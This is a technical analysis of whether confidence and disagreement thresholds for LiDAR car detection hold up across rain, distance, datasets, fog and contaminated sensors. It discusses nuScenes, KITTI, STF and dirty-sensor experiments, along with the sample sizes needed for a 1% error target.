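They start with the strictest threshold and loosen it step by step. At each step, a statistical test with a 5% error probability checks whether the average share is below the limit, and they keep the last threshold before the first failure. They then apply it unchanged in another condition. They use 45% of the frames to choose thresholds and another 45% to test them, and repeat the procedure with five random divisions of the same frames.

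ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), gives a reason to test a threshold in a second condition. It covers hazards that arise because a system isn't good enough for a situation, even if nothing has broken. The standard requires the remaining risk of a driving function to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle, and it requires an evaluation of how the system responds to "triggering conditions", the circumstances that can set off a hazardous reaction. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Patel and Jung, 2025) gives the example of fog that causes noise in a LiDAR point cloud. The standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment, so it doesn't settle whether evidence for a threshold chosen in sunshine also applies in rain.

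### From clear weather to rain

On nuScenes, the confidence-based signal barely changed in rain, with its median moving by at most 0.03 for both correct and wrong boxes. The table shows how a threshold chosen in clear weather for a 10% limit performed.

| Quantity | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for finding wrong boxes | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| Wrong boxes among all boxes | 33% | 42% |
| Wrong boxes among accepted boxes, all frames together | 12% | 17% |
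| Wrong boxes among accepted boxes, averaged over frames | 9% | 17% |

The signal's values and its ability to rank boxes held steady, yet the average share of accepted boxes that were wrong nearly doubled. This is possible because neither the medians nor the AUROC depends on how many wrong boxes there are.

In clear weather, 670 of every 1,000 boxes are correct and 330 are wrong. If the threshold accepts 72% of the correct boxes and 20% of the wrong ones, the vehicle accepts 482 correct boxes and 66 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted boxes are wrong. In rain, only 580 of every 1,000 boxes are correct. If the same threshold accepts the same proportions, the vehicle accepts 418 correct boxes and 84 wrong ones, and the wrong share rises to 17%. The measured shares are also 12% and 17%, so the increase in wrong boxes from 330 to 420 is enough to explain the whole rise.

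The average over frames rose more than the overall share because the wrong boxes were also spread differently across frames. Suppose one frame has nine accepted boxes, another has one, and one of the ten boxes is wrong. If the wrong box is in the frame with nine, the shares of wrong boxes in the two frames are 1/9 and 0, which average 5.6%. If it is the only box in the other frame, the shares are 0 and 1, which average 50%. In clear weather, the average over frames was lower than the overall share (9% against 12%), but in rain the two were equal. Wrong boxes must therefore have made up more of the output in frames with few accepted boxes than they did in clear weather.

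The signal finds wrong boxes about as well in rain as in clear weather. The small rise in AUROC means little, since the figures come from one split of the data and have no error margins. The signal looks poor for detecting rain itself. Patel and Jung didn't measure how well it separates rainy frames from clear ones, but the medians shifted by only 0.03. The extra wrong boxes would raise the average signal slightly. For instance, if wrong boxes had values 0.3 higher than correct ones, a rise of 9 percentage points in their share would add about 0.03 to the average, which ordinary differences between streets could easily hide.

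The steady scores are also somewhat too high in rain. If a score of 0.8 is accurate in clear weather, the odds that the box is correct are 4 to 1. The rise in wrong boxes from 33% to 42% multiplies those odds by about 0.68, to 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73. This assumes that the whole distribution of the signal, not just its median, stayed the same for each kind of box. If so, subtracting a constant from every logit would correct the scores, but the vehicle would first have to detect the rain.

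The rain may not have caused any of this. The 968 rainy frames come from only 24 scenes, which differ from the 4,449 clear frames in location and traffic as well as weather. A scene counts as rainy if its text description contains the word "rain", so the label doesn't distinguish a downpour from a wet road, and some "clear" scenes may have wet roads too. Heavy rain might well change the scores more. Patel and Jung removed the night scenes, so darkness can't explain the difference.

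### Longer distances and a different dataset

The ranking itself got worse at long range. The researchers split each dataset's boxes at the median distance, 34.8 m on KITTI and 21.4 m on nuScenes. The table shows the results for the signal based on box disagreement, along with a transfer between the two datasets.

| Change of condition | AUROC | Wrong boxes among all boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
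| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

On KITTI, the higher error rate at long range is probably a bigger problem than the drop in AUROC. The odds that a box is wrong are about six times as high at long range as at short range. Even if the threshold had accepted the same proportions of correct and wrong boxes at both ranges, a 10% share of wrong boxes among those accepted at short range would have become 41% at long range. Confidence and disagreement can therefore separate correct from wrong distant boxes reasonably well, and a threshold on either can still accept far too many wrong ones.

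Some of these "wrong" boxes may be real cars that nobody labelled. Among the wrong boxes that passed one short-range threshold on KITTI, 1,536 were inside the camera image and had almost no overlap with any labelled car and none with any other labelled object. Nobody has checked how many contain an unlabelled car. The strict overlap rule also counts a box around a real but distant car as wrong if the box is too far out of position.

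The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI went wrong for a different reason. Disagreement separated right boxes from wrong ones much better on KITTI, but its values were all lower there. The median for correct boxes was 0.12, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. As a result, a threshold that accepted 8% of the wrong boxes on nuScenes accepted about 25% on KITTI. The two datasets also involved separately trained detectors and different cities, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the sensor. It does show that a fixed threshold such as 0.2 doesn't mean the same thing in every setting for a signal like this.

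AUROC fell with distance but rose in rain and between the datasets. A researcher who compared AUROC alone would have concluded that the signal had improved under both of those changes, even though its threshold did worst under one of them.

### Meeting a 1% target by rejecting most cars

A limit of 10% wrong boxes is high for a vehicle that may brake for any of them. Patel and Jung set stricter limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before they computed any results, and used 5% and 10% only for exploration.

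At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the disagreement threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions of the data. Two transfers between near and far failed in some divisions, and no transfer between clear weather and rain failed. However, wherever a transferred threshold met the limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct boxes.

Even thresholds chosen and used in the same condition kept a median of at most 33%, so the change of condition was not the main cause. The signals don't separate correct boxes from wrong ones well enough for a 1% limit, because a few wrong boxes score as well as the best correct ones. Every confidence-based threshold at this limit was below 0.25, so it accepted only boxes that all four networks had found.

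A threshold can even meet the 1% limit by accepting almost no boxes. A frame without accepted boxes counts as zero, so a detector that accepts boxes in fewer than 1% of frames meets the limit even if all of those boxes are wrong. Something close to this happened when the researchers moved the disagreement threshold from KITTI to nuScenes, where it kept almost none of the correct boxes.

The 29% also leaves out cars that never got through the vote. On nuScenes, the merged boxes matched only 39.8% of the labelled cars, which include distant and barely visible ones. If a threshold kept 29% of those matched cars, the planning software would receive fewer than 12% of the labelled cars. The networks had trained for about half the usual time, so a better detector should lose fewer. Patel and Jung recommend also setting a target for the share of labelled cars that reach the planner, because rejecting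 boxes removes false alarms but adds missed objects.

A separate threshold for each condition would avoid some of the waste, but the vehicle would need to recognise the condition while driving. Distance is easy to recognise because every box has a position. Rain requires a separate signal, whose errors count towards the risk. A single threshold strict enough for all conditions needs no such signal. A common threshold for near and far distances never demonstrably exceeded its limit, though it kept fewer nearby cars than a threshold chosen for short range.

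### How many recordings a target needs

Frames from the same scene are not independent evidence, although all the decisions so far treat them that way. Labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart and a scene lasts about 20 seconds, so a detector that mistakes a parked trailer for a car may repeat the mistake in forty frames in a row.

The independence matters because it determines how much a run of good results can prove. Suppose the true rate of failures is just above a limit $\alpha$, and each of $n$ independent units (frames or whole recordings) either fails or doesn't. The chance that all $n$ look perfect anyway is about $(1-\alpha)^n$. To keep the chance of being fooled at or below $\delta$, the test needs

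$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With a limit of 1% and an error probability of 5%, this gives $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 = 298.1$, so choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent units with no wrong accepted boxes. Testing that threshold in another condition takes 368, because the error probability is split equally between the test's upper and lower bounds.

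For units that either pass or fail, an ordinary binomial test would need 299 units if none failed and 473 if one did. Tightening the limit to 0.1% would raise the requirement to 2,995 units, even with no failures. No condition in either dataset had that many frames for choosing a threshold, let alone that many recordings.

Both datasets have enough frames to test the 1% limit, but neither has enough recordings. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, and each part of the data contained only 9 to 12 rainy ones. Even 12 perfect scenes could support a limit no lower than about 22%. Of the 240 outcomes that Patel and Jung computed, 168 were clear when they counted frames, but only 5 were when they counted recordings, all of them passes at the exploratory 10% limit. The recorded data therefore can't establish whether any threshold meets the 1% target in another condition.

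The patterns in the frames could still be real. When the researchers split the data by whole recordings but still counted frames, every transfer that had failed in at least four of the five splits did so again. Those failures therefore can't be explained by neighbouring frames landing on both sides of a split. But the stated 5% error probability no longer holds, and the 24 rainy scenes may not be typical of rain.

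Under this bound, a claim about rain at the 1% limit needs at least 299 rainy scenes for choosing and 368 for testing, or 667 in total. At 20 seconds each, that is less than four hours of driving, but the scenes can't all be cut from one long drive, because they would share the same day and weather and so wouldn't be independent. If rain were as common as in the nuScenes validation set, where 24 of 150 scenes are rainy daytime ones, a fleet would have to record nearly 4,200 scenes to get 667 rainy ones.

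### Box uncertainty and entropy in dense fog

*Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on fog, and it doesn't favour the usual replacements for confidence. The paper presents UMoE, a system that combines LiDAR and camera detections according to how uncertain each one is. Lou, Song and colleagues trained their detectors on 3,686 clear-weather scenes from STF, a dataset of real recordings in good and bad weather, and tested them on clear, snowy and densely foggy scenes. They estimated uncertainty from ten dropout passes and a predicted box variance.

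In dense fog, the average box uncertainty of false detections rose sharply for the camera detector but fell slightly for the LiDAR detector SECOND. An alarm triggered by high LiDAR box uncertainty would therefore have been slightly less likely to react to these false detections in fog. The uncertainty may have fallen because fog hides distant surfaces, so SECOND produces fewer distant false boxes, which tend to have large uncertainties. The fog test has only 88 scenes, so the slight fall could also be due to chance, but there was clearly no strong rise.

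Entropy had a different problem in the LiDAR results, where false boxes could have lower average entropy than correct ones. As described earlier, two-class entropy is low for boxes with very low scores as well as those with very high scores. Correct boxes in bad weather often have middling scores, so an entropy alarm would flag them before the low-scoring false ones.

Lou and colleagues repaired the signal by combining the entropy $u$ with the score $s$:

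$$\frac{\mu_u}{\mu_u + \max(0,\; u-\mu_u-\sigma_u)} \cdot \frac{\mu_s}{\mu_s + \max(0,\; \mu_s+\sigma_s-s)}.$$

The constants $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity among correct boxes in the validation data. The result is lower for boxes that differ from these. If correct boxes have a mean score of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second factor is 0.88 for a typical correct box and 0.52 for a box with a score of 0.15. The low-scoring box now looks suspicious despite its low entropy, but only because the formula reintroduces the confidence score.

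In fog, the full system raised average precision for cars of moderate difficulty from 31.9 to 35.5 with SECOND as the LiDAR detector, and from 27.8 to 37.2 with PointPillars. These gains don't show that LiDAR uncertainty detected the fog, because the system also used the camera and its uncertainties. The researchers had also retrained both detectors to predict box variance, a change that alone had improved accuracy in Feng and colleagues' earlier LiDAR experiments.

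### Mud, oil and water on the sensor

The best evidence that detectors can be highly confident on corrupted real data comes from dirty sensors. Jati, Molan and colleagues (2024) put real contaminants on a LiDAR and recorded the result in *LIDAROC*. They found that detectors missed objects, reported objects where there were none, and made wrong detections with high confidence.

*False Confidence*, by Jati, Molan and colleagues, describes tests of a 128-channel LiDAR sensor with a contaminated cover. The team sprayed, dripped or dried contaminants onto the cover, using water, salt water, mud, dust, lubricating oil and foam at three levels each. Cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and reflectors stood about 5 m away in an underground passage, or 10 and 20 m away in an outdoor car park. The team then ran four detectors trained only on clean KITTI data: PointRCNN, SECOND, Part-A² and PointPillars.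 Mud and oil weakened the reflections and distorted the shapes of objects. In some cases, a detector missed a pedestrian or mistook part of the recording vehicle for an object on the road.

A follow-up paper gives the detailed counts. In *ANZIL* (2025), Jati, Molan and colleagues counted a frame as a "catastrophic mistake" in car detection if it had at least one wrong box with a score of 0.9 or more. A box was wrong if its centre was more than 1 m off along one horizontal axis or 0.5 m along the other. They repeated the count with a score threshold of 0.7.

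| Detector and score limit | Passage, 5 m | Outdoors, 10 m | Outdoors, 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, 0.9 | 2,639 | 604 | 804 |
| PointRCNN, 0.7 | 2,723 | 629 | 1,681 |
| SECOND, 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 7,641 |

High scores on false boxes were clearly a problem for PointRCNN. At 5 and 10 m, nearly all the frames that had a wrong box above 0.7 also had one above 0.9. The team reports that no frame at 10 m fell into its low-confidence groups. This can't be quite right, since lowering the threshold to 0.7 added 25 frames, but a confidence alarm would still have triggered on very few frames. At 5 and 20 m, contamination lowered the scores on some frames.

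SECOND looks almost perfect at a confidence threshold of 0.9 but very poor at 0.7. It seems to give lower scores in general, so the same threshold means something different for each detector, as it did for the disagreement signal on KITTI and nuScenes. A report that a detector makes no high-confidence mistakes is of little use unless the threshold suits that detector.

Foam, an even layer of mud, and oil caused most of the dangerous errors, along with water at 20 m. The PointRCNN errors add up to about 5% of the 78,000 frames, but there were far fewer separate failures, because each scenario supplied 600 frames of the same stationary objects. The 604 errors at 10 m could come from just two scenarios, and the 2,639 in the passage from five. The recordings show that high-confidence errors occur on dirty sensors, but not how often a dirty sensor on the road would cause one.

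The team proposes a separate check that examines the point cloud before the detector runs. It divides the cloud into blocks 0.5 m wide, links neighbouring blocks into a graph, and classifies the frame as clean or contaminated with a network of only 259 parameters. The researchers trained it on data from one of the three distances and tested it on the other two. It flagged between 97% and 100% of the frames in which PointRCNN made a high-confidence error. For SECOND at 20 m, with the limit at 0.7, it flagged 85% or 91% of such frames, depending on the training data.

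The check also discarded between 73% and 85% of the frames that PointRCNN had handled correctly and with high confidence. Nearly all of these discarded frames were correctly flagged as contaminated, but PointRCNN had still found the cars in them. A vehicle that stopped for every dirty frame would therefore lose most of its useful detections whenever the sensor was dirty, though the same alarm could sensibly switch on a cleaning system.

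The check also had some success on moving vehicles. When trained on data from the underground passage, it passed all 1,700 KITTI frames as clean, wrongly flagged 3.7% of 1,125 daytime nuScenes frames, and correctly flagged 95.1% of 1,700 frames from a drive with mud on the sensor. It was raining lightly during that drive, so water may have helped trigger the check. The training data also mattered a good deal. A version trained on the 20 m recordings flagged every muddy frame, but it also flagged 18% of the frames from the team's own drive with a clean sensor.
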